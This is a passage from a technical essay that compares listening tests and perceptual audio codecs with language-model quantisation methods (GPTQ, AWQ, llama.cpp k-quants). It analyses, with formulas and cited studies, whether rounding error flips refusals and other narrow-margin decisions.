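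However, screening makes a panel less representative. Marston and Mason used a different test, but they too rejected some listeners. Those rejected could not tell the original from a copy with the frequencies above 10,000 Hz removed, and most were over 50. Researchers can learn a lot about sensitive listeners from a panel chosen like this, but almost nothing about people with poor hearing, who may be unusual in other ways.

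The choice of excerpts matters as much as the choice of listeners. According to the ITU, experimenters must search for difficult excerpts separately for each codec, because no excerpt is hard for all of them. They may use anything a station might broadcast, but not artificial signals built to break a particular codec. They should also consider how often each kind of material occurs.

If listeners hear no difference, the standard also requires the experimenters to show that the test could have revealed one. They can do this by mixing in faults that experts, but not other people, are known to hear. If any listener misses these faults, the experimenters cannot interpret the apparent transparency and must replace that listener and repeat the test.

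### How a mean grade hides a failure

Even a well-run test can mislead if readers look only at the average. These are invented grades for two codecs.

| Excerpt | Codec A | Codec B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Orchestra | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Pop song | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Accordion | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Harpsichord | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Castanets | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| **Mean** | **4.57** | **4.57** |

The two codecs have the same mean, but Codec B ruins the castanets. Without that excerpt, Codec B's mean would be 4.92 and Codec A's would be 4.56, so Codec B would look better.

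For links between studios, ITU therefore sets two limits on grades after eight codecs in a row. Mean grades should generally exceed 4.5, and the worst excerpt should not fall below 4. ITU's 2025 revision keeps both limits. On these grades, Codec A would pass, but Codec B would fail only if the test included castanets.

The second limit does not protect an unusual listener, because each excerpt's grade is an average across listeners. If 19 listeners give an excerpt 5.0 and one gives it 2.0, the mean is 4.85. To find that listener, an analyst has to check the individual grades.

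### MUSHRA and PEAQ

BS.1116 is slow and suits only small faults. For codecs with more obvious faults, engineers use MUSHRA, in which a listener compares several versions of an excerpt at once and scores each from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and at least one deliberately poor copy, called an anchor, usually with everything above 3,500 Hz removed. As Sporer and Dick explain, analysts now discard the scores of listeners who rate the hidden original below 90.

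A codec's MUSHRA score depends partly on which other codecs are in the test, since listeners tend to spread their scores over the whole scale whatever they hear. *MUSHRA–1S* (2025) tries to reduce this by testing one codec at a time against a fixed reference and anchor, but listeners then can't compare codecs directly. The anchors are muffled recordings, and Marston and Mason found that these sound so unlike badly coded ones that listeners struggled to compare the two.

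PEAQ is a program designed to predict the grades that listeners would give in a BS.1116 test. It runs the original and the coded version through a model of the ear, measures the difference in several ways, and uses a neural network to combine the measurements into one number from 0 (no audible fault) to −4 (very annoying). It is quick enough to check far more files than a panel could. Marston and Mason used it to screen 39 chains of codecs, and left the three it rated best out of the listening test, assuming they were good enough.

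That use is risky because PEAQ and the encoder both rely on models of typical hearing. If the two models have the same error, PEAQ will not detect a fault that people can hear. Traditional measures like PEAQ can also score newer codecs that generate speech with neural networks too low, since the output can sound natural without matching the original closely.

According to a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, these newer codecs may also replace one speech sound with another while the overall quality still seems high. A listener who grades only the quality might give full marks to a clear recording of the wrong word, so the draft calls for tests of whether people can identify the individual sounds.

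## How quantisation methods choose which weights to protect

Round-to-nearest, the simplest way to quantise a language model, uses nothing like an audio encoder's model of hearing. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, run sample text through the model and try to preserve its layers' outputs on that text. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, instead chose by trial and error which parts of a model to give more bits.

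### Round-to-nearest

Round-to-nearest needs a rounding step for each group of weights. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, give the usual rule for *N* bits:

Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1)

The step size depends on the largest weight in the group, so one large weight makes the rounding coarser for the others in the group. In the earlier example, a 4-bit step of 0.1 rounded a weight of 0.04 to 0. If the largest weight in the group were 0.24, the step would be 0.03 and the same weight would round to 0.03.

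Smaller groups limit this effect but take more space. Storing a 16-bit step size for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, while storing one for every 32 adds half a bit. Some formats also store an offset for each group, which can help when the weights are not centred on zero (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*).

Round-to-nearest usually works well at 8 bits but is unreliable at 4 and below. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage by perplexity, which is a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, perplexity rose from 8.34 at 16 bits to 10.54 at 4 bits, which is worse than a 16-bit model with 13 billion weights. At 3 bits it was about 7,300, so the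 model was useless. These tests used one step size for each row of a weight matrix, and using a separate step size for each smaller group of weights would have given better results.

### GPTQ

A layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers, called activations, by a matrix of weights *W*. Let each column of *X* hold the activations that one token of calibration text produces. GPTQ looks for quantised weights Q(*W*) that minimise

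||*WX* − Q(*W*)*X*||²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the original layer's outputs and the quantised layer's outputs on the calibration text. It works as follows:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and record the activations that reach the layer.
2. Fix the set of values that each weight can take.
3. Round the first column of weights.
4. Change the columns that are still unrounded so that they cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.
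5. Round the next column, including any change from step 4, and continue to the last.

Step 4 relies on the matrix *H* = 2*XX*ᵀ, which measures how strongly the activations vary together. A change to one weight can cancel an error in another only when the activations they multiply vary together.

GPTQ takes about four hours to quantise OPT-175B on one graphics processor. The quantised model's perplexity was 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits, far better than with round-to-nearest. The calibration data were 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each from crawled web pages, which presumably contain very few examples of a chat model refusing a request. Frantar and colleagues noted that they had concentrated on standard measures such as perplexity, and called for a thorough study of other effects, especially on bias.

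### Weights that the calibration text hardly uses

The objective does not constrain a weight whose input is zero throughout the calibration text. Suppose a layer's output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the weights are 0.66 and 0.13, and the rounding step is 0.1. On every calibration token, *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. If *w*₁ is rounded to 0.7, the squared error is 0.04² = 0.0016 per token, whether *w*₂ is rounded to 0.1 or to −0.8. But on a later prompt where *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 2, the original output is 0.92, while rounding *w*₂ to 0.1 gives 0.90 and rounding it to −0.8 gives −0.90.

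No practical method would choose −0.8 arbitrarily, but GPTQ does change weights that the calibration text uses only slightly, to cancel rounding errors in other weights. Suppose *x*₂ is always a tenth of *x*₁ in the calibration text. Rounding *w*₁ up to 0.7 adds 0.04 to the output. To cancel this, GPTQ has to lower *w*₂ by 0.4, because *w*₂ has only a tenth of the effect. That takes *w*₂ from 0.13 to −0.27, which rounds to −0.3.

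| Method | Weights | Squared error per calibration token | Output on the later prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.66, 0.13 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Round-to-nearest | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.00137 | 0.90 |
| GPTQ | 0.7, −0.3 | 0.000009 | 0.10 |

GPTQ's error is about 150 times smaller on the calibration text, but its output error is 41 times larger on the later prompt. These made-up numbers exaggerate the problem, because a real layer can spread the correction over thousands of weights and GPTQ adds a small constant to the diagonal of *H* to discourage large changes. In this example, the constant would reduce the change from 0.4 to about 0.27.

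Lin and colleagues tested how much the choice of calibration text affects a quantised model. They quantised OPT-6.7B to 3 bits with GPTQ, using either medical abstracts or company emails as calibration data, and measured its perplexity on both. Calibrating on the other kind of text, rather than the same kind, raised perplexity by 2.3 on the abstracts and 4.9 on the emails. With AWQ, their own method, the increases were 0.6 and 0.5. The choice of calibration text can therefore matter a good deal, at least at 3 bits, but they did not test refusals or any other safety behaviour.

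### AWQ

Lin and colleagues developed AWQ from an experiment on which weights matter most. They rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B to 3 bits but left a few channels at 16 bits. A channel is one activation and the column of weights it multiplies.

| Channels left at 16 bits | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23.54 |
| 1%, chosen at random | 24.23 |
| 1%, with the largest weights | 22.37 |
| 1%, with the largest activations | 11.39 |
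| All | 10.86 |

Protecting the channels with the largest activations prevented nearly all the damage from quantisation. Choosing channels by the size of their weights was hardly better than choosing them at random.

Storing a few channels at a different precision complicates the hardware implementation, so AWQ protects them by scaling. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor *s* before rounding and divides the activation by *s*, which leaves their product unchanged apart from the rounding. The rounding error is still at most half a step, but the smaller activation reduces its effect on the output. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.13 normally rounds to 0.1, an error of 0.03. If *s* is 2, the weight becomes 0.26 and rounds to 0.3, which acts like a weight of 0.15 because the activation is halved. The error is then 0.02, and the largest possible error falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

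Too much scaling increases error, because a scaled weight can become the largest in its group and widen the quantisation step for the others. Doubling the weights in the top 1% of channels lowered perplexity to 11.92, but quadrupling them gave 12.36. AWQ therefore sets each channel's scaling factor to its average activation size raised to a power between 0 and 1. It tries a range of powers and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least on the calibration text.

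AWQ needs only averages from the calibration text, which is probably why the choice of text affected it less than it affected GPTQ. But an average can hide a strong activation that is rare. A channel with an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000, and 0 on the rest, averages 0.01. A channel that is always at 1 averages 1, so AWQ gives it more protection, even if the first channel helps the model recognise requests for nerve agents.

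### k-quants and measured bits per weight

In the 4-bit version of the k-quants, a family of formats in llama.cpp, 256 weights form a block of eight groups, each with its own step and offset. Modular's *block_Q4_K* layout uses 1,024 bits for the weights, 96 for the groups' steps and offsets, and 32 for two numbers that apply to the whole block, for a total of 1,152 bits, or 4.5 per weight.

A quantised model file usually mixes several formats. llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, the code change that introduced the k-quants, used a 5-bit format for the matrix that produces the logits. The stated reason was "per convention". A later llama.cpp change, *Quantization improvements for k_quants*, gave more bits to two kinds of matrix in the first two layers. In one 4-bit mixture, this lowered LLaMA-2's perplexity from 6.00 to 5.91 and made the file about 1% larger.

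According to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), nobody explicitly set out the reasons for the k-quants' design. Kurt describes a process of online discussion and code changes, with advice to users based mostly on anecdotes and perplexity. The mixtures need no calibration text, but perplexity on some text guided at least part of their design. Someone making a file can also supply calibration text, from which llama.cpp calculates an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most on that text. The instructions for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool highly recommend this step but do not require it. The documentation for its *imatrix* tool uses a file called "wiki.train.raw" as an example. Two files with the same label may therefore have been made with different calibration texts, or with none.

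Mixing formats also makes labels a poor guide to size. For Llama-3.1-8B, llama.cpp lists 4.89 bits per weight for Q4_K_M, 3.16 for Q2_K and 2.00 for IQ1_S, while Kurt's description puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5. The smallest and largest discrepancies that Ferrara measured both came from the same "2-bit" format, which took 2.220 bits per weight in Gemma-4-31B and 2.789 in Qwen3.6-27B. Inside the Qwen file, the layers' largest matrices had 2.14 bits per weight, the attention matrices (which combine information from different tokens) 3.55, and the output matrix 4.53. Two "2-bit" models in an experiment may therefore be compressed by different amounts, and even the measured average does not show which parts of a model lost the most precision.

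### Rounding during training

All the methods so far start from a trained model. In quantisation-aware training, the model uses rounded weights while it is still learning, so training can adjust the weights to work well after rounding. The rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the training algorithm has to substitute an approximate slope. Quantisation-aware training takes much more computation than GPTQ or AWQ.

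The Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K2.6 in a 4-bit format after this kind of training. The copy described in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* approximates that design, using 4 bits for most of the specialised subnetworks' weights and 8 for everything else, an average of 4.549 bits per weight. When a model is trained this way, the training data replaces the calibration text. If that data includes harmful requests and refusals, the model can learn to refuse with its weights already rounded.

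### Ferrara's coverage bound

Ferrara turns the worry about calibration text into an inequality. Let a behaviour's margin be the difference in logits between the response that shows the behaviour and the alternative. Let *sⱼ* be the amount by which the margin changes per unit change in weight *j*, and let *Hⱼ* measure how sharply the model's loss (its training error) on the calibration text rises when that weight changes. The behaviour's calibration coverage is the average of *Hⱼ*, weighted by how much the behaviour depends on each weight:

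*C* = Σ *sⱼ*²*Hⱼ* / Σ *sⱼ*²

Suppose the quantiser divides its bits in the way that does least harm on the calibration text. The error in weight *j* then has a variance of θ/*Hⱼ*, where θ is larger when there are fewer bits to go round. Adding up the effects on the margin gives a variance of θ Σ *sⱼ*²/*Hⱼ*, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) turns this into

σ² ≥ θ · Σ *sⱼ*² / *C*

In words, if a behaviour relies on weights that hardly matter for the calibration text, rounding can shift its margin a lot.

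Suppose two weights have *H*₁ = 100 and *H*₂ = 1, and θ = 0.01. A behaviour that depends only on the first weight, with *s*₁ = 1, has a coverage of 100, and the standard deviation of its margin shift is about 0.01. A behaviour that depends only on the second weight, with *s*₂ = 1, has a coverage of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, ten times as large.

High coverage does not guarantee a small shift, because the bound only sets a minimum. If a third behaviour depends equally on both weights, with *s*₁ = *s*₂ = 1, its coverage is 50.5 and the bound allows a shift as small as 0.02. The actual shift is still about 0.1, because most of it comes from the poorly covered weight. Ferrara argues that refusals survive partly because chat text in the calibration data gives them higher coverage, but higher coverage alone would not ensure that they survive.

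The proof also assumes several things about the quantiser and the model:

- The loss on the calibration text is a quadratic function of the weights near their original values.
- Each weight affects that loss independently of the others.
- The quantiser can divide precision freely among individual weights.
- The margin changes in proportion to the rounding error.

Real quantisers fit this description poorly. GPTQ gives every weight in a layer the same number of bits. After rounding some weights, it adjusts the others to compensate for the error, which works only because the weights do not affect the output independently. The k-quants set the number of bits for each matrix as a whole. Round-to-nearest does not use calibration text.

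Ferrara also assumes, without measuring it, that safety behaviours have low coverage. The evidence is that ability scores held up under compression while open-ended stereotyping got worse. But when an independent judge rescored the answers to the main stereotype test, the stereotyping rate was roughly flat from 4 bits to 1. The bound reasonably explains how calibration could leave a behaviour unprotected, but experiments have not yet shown that this happens to refusals or stereotyping.

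### The codec and the quantiser compared

GPTQ and AWQ use calibration text to determine which rounding errors count as small, roughly as an audio codec uses the hearing of a typical listener. The text and the listener both stand in for the people who will use the result, so the rounding may work for the people they represent and fail for others.

| | MP3 encoder | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ and AWQ |
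| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it rounds | Frequency values of one recording | Weights | Weights |
| What stands for the user | Results of hearing experiments | Nothing | Calibration text |
| How often it sets the rounding | For every frame | Once | Once |
| Why an error may do little harm | Another sound masks it | The error is small | The error has little effect on the calibration text |

The comparison with audio masking fails for round-to-nearest. A large weight causes the small weights in its group to be rounded more coarsely, which looks a little like masking. But the large weight does not make those small weights matter less, whereas a loud sound makes quiet sounds near it harder to hear. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, weight size was almost useless for choosing which channels to protect.

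Another difference is that an MP3 encoder adapts its rounding to each frame, whereas a quantiser fixes the weight errors once for all prompts. The effect of each error still varies between prompts, because the error is multiplied by an activation that depends on the text. A codec that worked like GPTQ would analyse a few hundred recordings, set how coarsely to round each band, and use those settings for all other music.

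The weights also contain nothing that corresponds to a louder sound covering a quieter one. An error in a weight has no effect while the activation it multiplies is zero, but it has its full effect when a prompt makes that activation nonzero. The closest equivalent to a masking threshold in a language model is the margin between its scores for two responses, since a shift smaller than the margin doesn't change which response scores higher. None of these quantisation methods calculates that margin for refusals.

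### Hearing models inside neural networks

A few researchers have used masking to make neural networks for sound smaller or faster. Zhen, Sivaraman and colleagues (2018), in *On Psychoacoustically Weighted Cost Functions Towards Resource-Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to remove noise from speech. They gave each error in the output a weight of

log₁₀(*P*/*G* + 1)

where *P* is the power of the clean speech at that time and frequency and *G* is the masking threshold there. An error where the speech is 20 dB above the threshold gets a weight of about 2, and one where it is 10 dB below gets about 0.04. The network can therefore concentrate on errors that people would hear.

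This training improved the overall perceptual score for all 12 network sizes that Zhen and colleagues tried. Small networks lost less perceived quality than the usual measures of error suggested. However, the scores came from software, and the networks removed slightly less background noise. Zhen and colleagues left the question of how to use masking when quantising a network's weights for future work.

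In *Hearing's Blind Spots*, Aayush Gupta took a first step towards saving computation in speech synthesis by deleting parts of finished speech from two synthesisers, Piper and Kokoro. One rule deleted the quietest parts first, another started with the parts that a hearing model rated as best masked, and a third chose at random. Gupta then scored the results with PESQ, a program that predicts how good speech will sound to listeners. An unaltered recording scores about 4.64.

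| Half of the sound deleted | Piper | Kokoro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quietest first | 4.46 | 3.42 |
| Best masked first | 3.60 | 2.10 |
| Random | 1.19 | 1.22 |

Deleting the quietest parts first also gave the best average when Gupta deleted 10% or 30%, or used a second hearing model. Gupta concludes that the experiment provides "no support" for the expected advantage of masking. One possible reason is that two sounds can mask each other, so deleting both removes something a listener would have heard.

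The result is weak evidence against masking itself, because it relies on an automatic score that excludes frequencies above 8,000 Hz, and Gupta was the only listener in a small follow-up test. The deletions also saved no computation, because they came after the synthesiser had finished. Both studies apply masking to the sound a network produces, where masking can occur in the listener's ear. A language model's weights produce text, so a hearing model cannot identify which weights a quantiser should protect.

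## Which behaviours rounding error changes first

Round-to-nearest treats the weights involved in refusing a request the same way as those involved in arithmetic. If refusals or any other behaviour still change before the rest, something must make that behaviour more fragile. The model may give the behaviour only slightly more probability than its alternative. Training may have required the behaviour so rarely that it had little effect on the weights. Developers may also have added the behaviour late in training, through weight changes smaller than a rounding step.

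Of these, only weak reinforcement is a kind of rarity. Small margins and small updates would make rare behaviours fragile only if rare behaviours tend to have them.

### Small margins

Suppose a model prefers refusing to complying by a margin of *m* logits. Rounding changes each weight *j* by an error *eⱼ*, and for small errors the margin changes by about

ε = Σ *sⱼ* · *eⱼ*

where *sⱼ* is the change in the margin per unit change in that weight. With a rounding step of Δ, each error lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and has a variance of about Δ²/12. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of ε is

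σ = (Δ/√12) · √(Σ *sⱼ*²)

A sum of very many small independent terms roughly follows a normal distribution, here with a mean of zero. The preference reverses when ε is less than −*m*, so

P(flip) = Φ(−*m*/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. Removing one bit doubles the rounding step and therefore doubles σ. Rounding the same model twice gives the same result, so the formula does not describe repeated attempts at one prompt. It estimates how many out of a large number of prompts with the same margin will flip.

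Suppose σ is 2 logits at 4 bits, 2% of prompts have a margin of 1, and the rest have a margin of 8.

| Bits | σ | Flips at margin 1 | Flips at margin 8 | Flips overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2.3% | almost none | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1 | 16% | almost none | 0.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 40% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 45% | 16% | 16% |

At 4 bits nearly a third of the fragile prompts flip, but the total changes by only 0.6%. At 3 bits about three quarters of the flips come from prompts with wide margins. On this model, rounding mainly affects fragile prompts only within a certain range of precision, and below that range it affects prompts with wide margins too.

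The fragile prompts in this example flip because their margin is 1, not because they are only 2% of the total. If the model refuses a request for help with a nerve agent by a margin of 8, a 4-bit copy will almost certainly refuse it too, even if such requests come up only once in a million conversations.

Rounding error can also turn compliance into refusal, with the same 31% chance when the model complies by a margin of 1. If equal numbers of prompts lie on each side, the refusal rate will not change. Ferrara uses the formula to argue that stereotyping can only increase as precision falls, but this holds only if most prompts start on the unprejudiced side.

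Ferrara also rearranges the formula to find how many bits a behaviour needs. To keep flips below 1%, σ must be less than *m*/2.33. In the example, that takes about 3.2 bits for a margin of 8 and 6.2 bits for a margin of 1. Each halving of the margin requires one more bit, so no single precision suits every behaviour.

### Flip rates by margin

The best direct evidence comes from models that make one decision at a time, because their margins are easy to measure. A speaker-verification system compares two recordings and accepts them as the same voice if a similarity score exceeds a threshold. In *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification*, Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) counted how often quantisation turned a right decision into a wrong one. The results below are for the smaller of two networks on VoxCeleb1-H, the hardest of the three test sets that resembled the training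 data.

| Original score's distance from the threshold | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 0.01 | 20.4% | 21.4% | 23.9% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.14% | 0.37% | 3.35% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.0002% | 0.0006% | 0.016% |

Going from 4 bits to 2 raised the flip rate by only a sixth for the decisions closest to the threshold, but 80-fold for the most distant ones. The formula predicts this pattern, because a decision very close to the threshold has a nearly even chance of flipping even when the disturbance is small, while a distant one flips only when the disturbance is large.

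However, the average change in score only about doubled from 4 bits to 2, rather than doubling with each bit removed. It was 0.0147 at 4 bits, 0.0175 at 3 and 0.0301 at 2. A likely reason is that Leguillier and colleagues retrained the network at each precision, which let the weights adapt to the rounding. The changes were also partly systematic. At 2 bits, scores for matching voices fell and scores for different voices rose, which brought both closer to the threshold.

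Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested plain rounding on Laya, a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and chooses among named options. They measured the margin between the top option and the next-highest option before and after rounding, and fitted a line to the results. The slope was close to 1, so rounding mostly added a constant shift and some random spread to the margin.

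| Bits | Spread of the changes in margin | Constant shift | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.43 | +0.04 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.30 | −0.43 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 2.47 | −1.23 | 15.3% |

Here the spread grew by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 for each bit removed, close to the predicted doubling. A fit on half the questions predicted the flip rate on the other half to within 1.3 percentage points. The simple formula does not include the downward shift at low precision. Part of this shift may come from how Khan and Tiwari measured the margin, because with several rival options, random changes only have to raise one of them to shrink the top option's lead.

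In the same experiment, the effect of small margins could easily be mistaken for an effect of rarity. On questions like those in its training data, Laya's median margin was 5.7, and 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of its decisions. On 800 unfamiliar questions from public tests, the median margin was 0.7, and rounding changed 21.4%. Of the unfamiliar questions, 59% had a margin below 1, compared with 4% of the familiar ones.

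A third set of questions separates the two explanations better, because its option names never appeared in training but only 7% of its margins were below 1. Its flip rate matched or exceeded the rate on the familiar questions in only 17 of 35 ways of compressing the model. At 4 bits, 10.6% of its decisions changed, which might suggest that unfamiliarity does some harm of its own. Overall, there is strong evidence for this model that margins matter and no consistent evidence that unfamiliar option names add to the damage.

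A study of sixteen language models reached a slightly different conclusion. According to Khan and Tiwari, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama's *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026) proposes that quantisation shrinks margins roughly in proportion:

*m*′ ≈ *c* · *m* + *b*

where *c* is usually less than 1. Shrinking a margin doesn't reverse it, but leaves less room for the random part of the change. If *c* is 0.8, *b* is 0 and σ is 2, the flip rate at margin 1 rises only from 31% to 34%, while at margin 8 it rises from 0.003% to 0.07%, about 22 times as high. Shrinkage would therefore make rounding less selective. Laya showed almost none, but Wu and colleagues tested models more like the chat models in question here.

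### Where the formula goes wrong

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the formula on reward models, which developers use to score answers when training chat models. They quantised eight of these models to 4 bits by several methods and checked which of two answers each model scored higher. Between 89% and 100% of the flips in this ranking occurred where the original margin was less than 2σ.

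Flips in opposite directions sometimes nearly cancelled out. One model with a billion weights changed its preference on 119 of 2,985 pairs, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Larger models were more robust, mainly because fewer of their decisions were close. The share of margins within 2σ of a tie was 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 7.0% in one with 8 billion.

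The formula was much worse at predicting how many decisions would flip. It predicted too many in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantisation method. For the smallest model with one common 4-bit format, for example, it predicted that 5.2% of decisions would flip, but only 3.8% did.

Shewale and colleagues also tested chat models as judges, which compare two answers and reply "A" or "B". The formula predicted too few flips in two of six cases. In the worse of the two, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%, because many flips occurred at margins of 3 to 5σ, where they would be almost absent under a normal distribution. Of the models here, these judges are the closest to a chat model deciding whether to refuse, so a wide margin may protect a refusal less than the formula suggests.

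A quantiser that reproduces the original model more accurately does not necessarily preserve more of its decisions. GPTQ, for example, does not account for which decisions are close. On the same billion-weight reward model, its reconstruction was three times as accurate as that of round-to-nearest, but it changed 9.2% of preferences, while round-to-nearest changed 7.0%.

Close decisions can flip without any quantisation. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes three small decision models whose developers merged an adapter (a small set of extra weights from later training) into the main 16-bit weights. The merged and unmerged models should be equivalent, but numerical differences changed 0.45 to 0.68% of the top choices. Quantising the merged models to 8 bits changed another 0.81 to 1.08%, while accuracy over 307,900 decisions moved by at most 0.018 percentage points. Some of the flips attributed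 to low precision might therefore happen after any small numerical change.

### Are the margins of safety behaviours small?

Ferrara argues that behaviours that developers train for directly, such as refusing overtly harmful requests, have wide margins, while avoiding unprompted stereotypes has a narrow one. This would explain why refusal scores stay flat while open-ended answers get worse. However, Ferrara infers the margins from those results rather than measuring them, so the results cannot also confirm the explanation.

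The simplest version of the model, in which every prompt has the same margin, does not fit the data. Only one judge's scores showed a steady increase in stereotyping on the main stereotype test, and by those scores the rate was 4.2% at 5.235 bits per weight and 5.3% at 2.789. Under the model, a rate of 4.2% implies a margin of 1.73σ. Removing 2.446 bits should make σ about 5.4 times as large, which would raise the rate to 38%. A mixture of mostly wide margins and a few narrow ones could fit the data better, but a mixture can fit almost any three points. Ferrara accepts that the three measurements, the last at about 1 bit, cannot confirm the formula.

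Open-ended answers may be fragile even if their margins are wide, because they are long. A model may settle whether to refuse in its first few words, but an answer of 300 tokens has many places where a stereotype could appear. If rounding introduced a stereotype at each token with a probability of 0.1%, and the tokens were independent, about 26% of answers would contain one. With σ at 2, that probability corresponds to a margin of 6.2 at every token. Real tokens are not independent, but the example shows why a tester can't compare a short refusal and a long answer by the margin of a single token.

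The formula also treats each choice as all or nothing, which is accurate if the program always picks the most likely token. But chat programs often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and then a change can matter without reversing the margin. For example, lowering a margin from 2 to 1 raises the chance of picking the less likely of two tokens from 12% to 27%.

Ferrara extends the formula to cover how badly a behaviour fails as well as how often. At margin 1, the average flip ends up 1.3 logits past the tie when σ is 2, and 2.9 logits past it when σ is 4. Ferrara therefore predicts, without having tested it, that a more compressed model would both endorse stereotypes more often and prefer them more strongly. The stereotypes would not necessarily be more harmful, since a model can strongly prefer a mild one.

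### Weak reinforcement in training

Ferrara's argument that rarely reinforced behaviours degrade first comes from information theory. Suppose an encoder has to store several independent signals with a limited number of bits, and wants the smallest total squared error. Let signal *k* have variance λ*ₖ*, a measure of its strength. If the signals follow normal distributions, the best solution sets one error level θ for all of them. A signal stronger than θ gets

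½ log₂(λ*ₖ*/θ) bits

and has an error of θ. A weaker signal gets no bits, and the encoder loses it completely. This method is called reverse water-filling: θ is like a water level that rises as the number of bits falls and submerges the weakest signals first.

For signals with variances of 16, 4 and 1, the results are as follows.

| Total bits | θ | Bits for each signal | Share of each signal's variance lost |
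| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.6%, 6%, 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 6%, 25%, 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 25%, 100%, 100% |

An MP3 encoder removes a faint frequency band beside a loud one when it gives the faint band no bits. If behaviours were like these bands, and the ones that training seldom reinforced were the weakest, compression would remove the rarest behaviours first.

Several steps of this argument are doubtful. Ferrara points out that real quantisers do not allocate their bits optimally and do not delete weak directions outright. That leaves the earlier argument about fixed rounding steps, which doesn't need an optimal quantiser but still assumes that more frequent reinforcement strengthens the signal along a behaviour's direction in the weights.

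Behaviours reinforced more often in training are plausibly stronger, but frequency is an uncertain guide to how much a behaviour altered the weights. Each training step that reinforces a behaviour shifts the weights a little further towards it. These shifts usually get smaller as the model learns, so the thousandth refusal may add much less than the tenth. A rare example that the model predicted poorly can also cause a large change.

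Another problem is that Ferrara assumes a behaviour's signal varies "across contexts", but a trained model's weights are the same for every prompt. The activations do vary between prompts, but Ferrara doesn't explain how to get from their variance to that of the weights. Reverse water-filling is therefore better seen as an analogy for what might happen than as a derivation.

### What compressed image classifiers forget

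Ferrara cites experiments on image classifiers as support. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 copies of each classifier in every setting and tested whether any class of image lost or gained accuracy relative to the overall average. These are some of their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images whose usual label changed |
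| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| Half the weights deleted | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of the weights deleted | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Deleting 90% of the weights reduced overall accuracy by about four percentage points but significantly affected 637 of the 1,000 classes. Quantisation affected far fewer, with 58 at 16 bits and 119 at 8 bits. At a 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance, so the 16-bit result is hardly evidence of damage, but the 8-bit result is well above chance.

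Moving to 16 bits changed the usual label of 2,019 images, though overall accuracy was nearly the same. Fixed-point 8-bit weights raised the count only slightly, to 2,093. Many of these images were probably so close to a tie that almost any change would have altered their label.

Hooker and colleagues' own results support this reading. The uncompressed classifier was right on only 40% of a sample of the images that pruning affected, compared with 77% of all images. They also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, without telling them which ones pruning had affected. The affected images were more likely than the others to need fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab (44% against 9%), to show several objects (59% against 40%), and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%).

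Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression harms accuracy on the "long tail", the many kinds of example that are each infrequent, but difficulty may explain some of that harm. A picture of both a canoe and a paddle is hard to label however many such pictures the classifier has seen. ImageNet's classes are also roughly equal in size, so differences between them cannot come mainly from how often each appeared in training. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), by Hooker and a different group of colleagues, made a stronger case for rarity. It found that pruning disproportionately harmed performance on underrepresented features in photographs of faces. That finding may not extend to quantisation, which did far less uneven damage than pruning in the earlier experiments.

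### Texts that many quantisation methods damage

A more direct test, on language models, gave nearly the opposite result. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantised four models with 7 to 70 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits and measured how much worse they became at predicting the text of each of 10,000 web documents.

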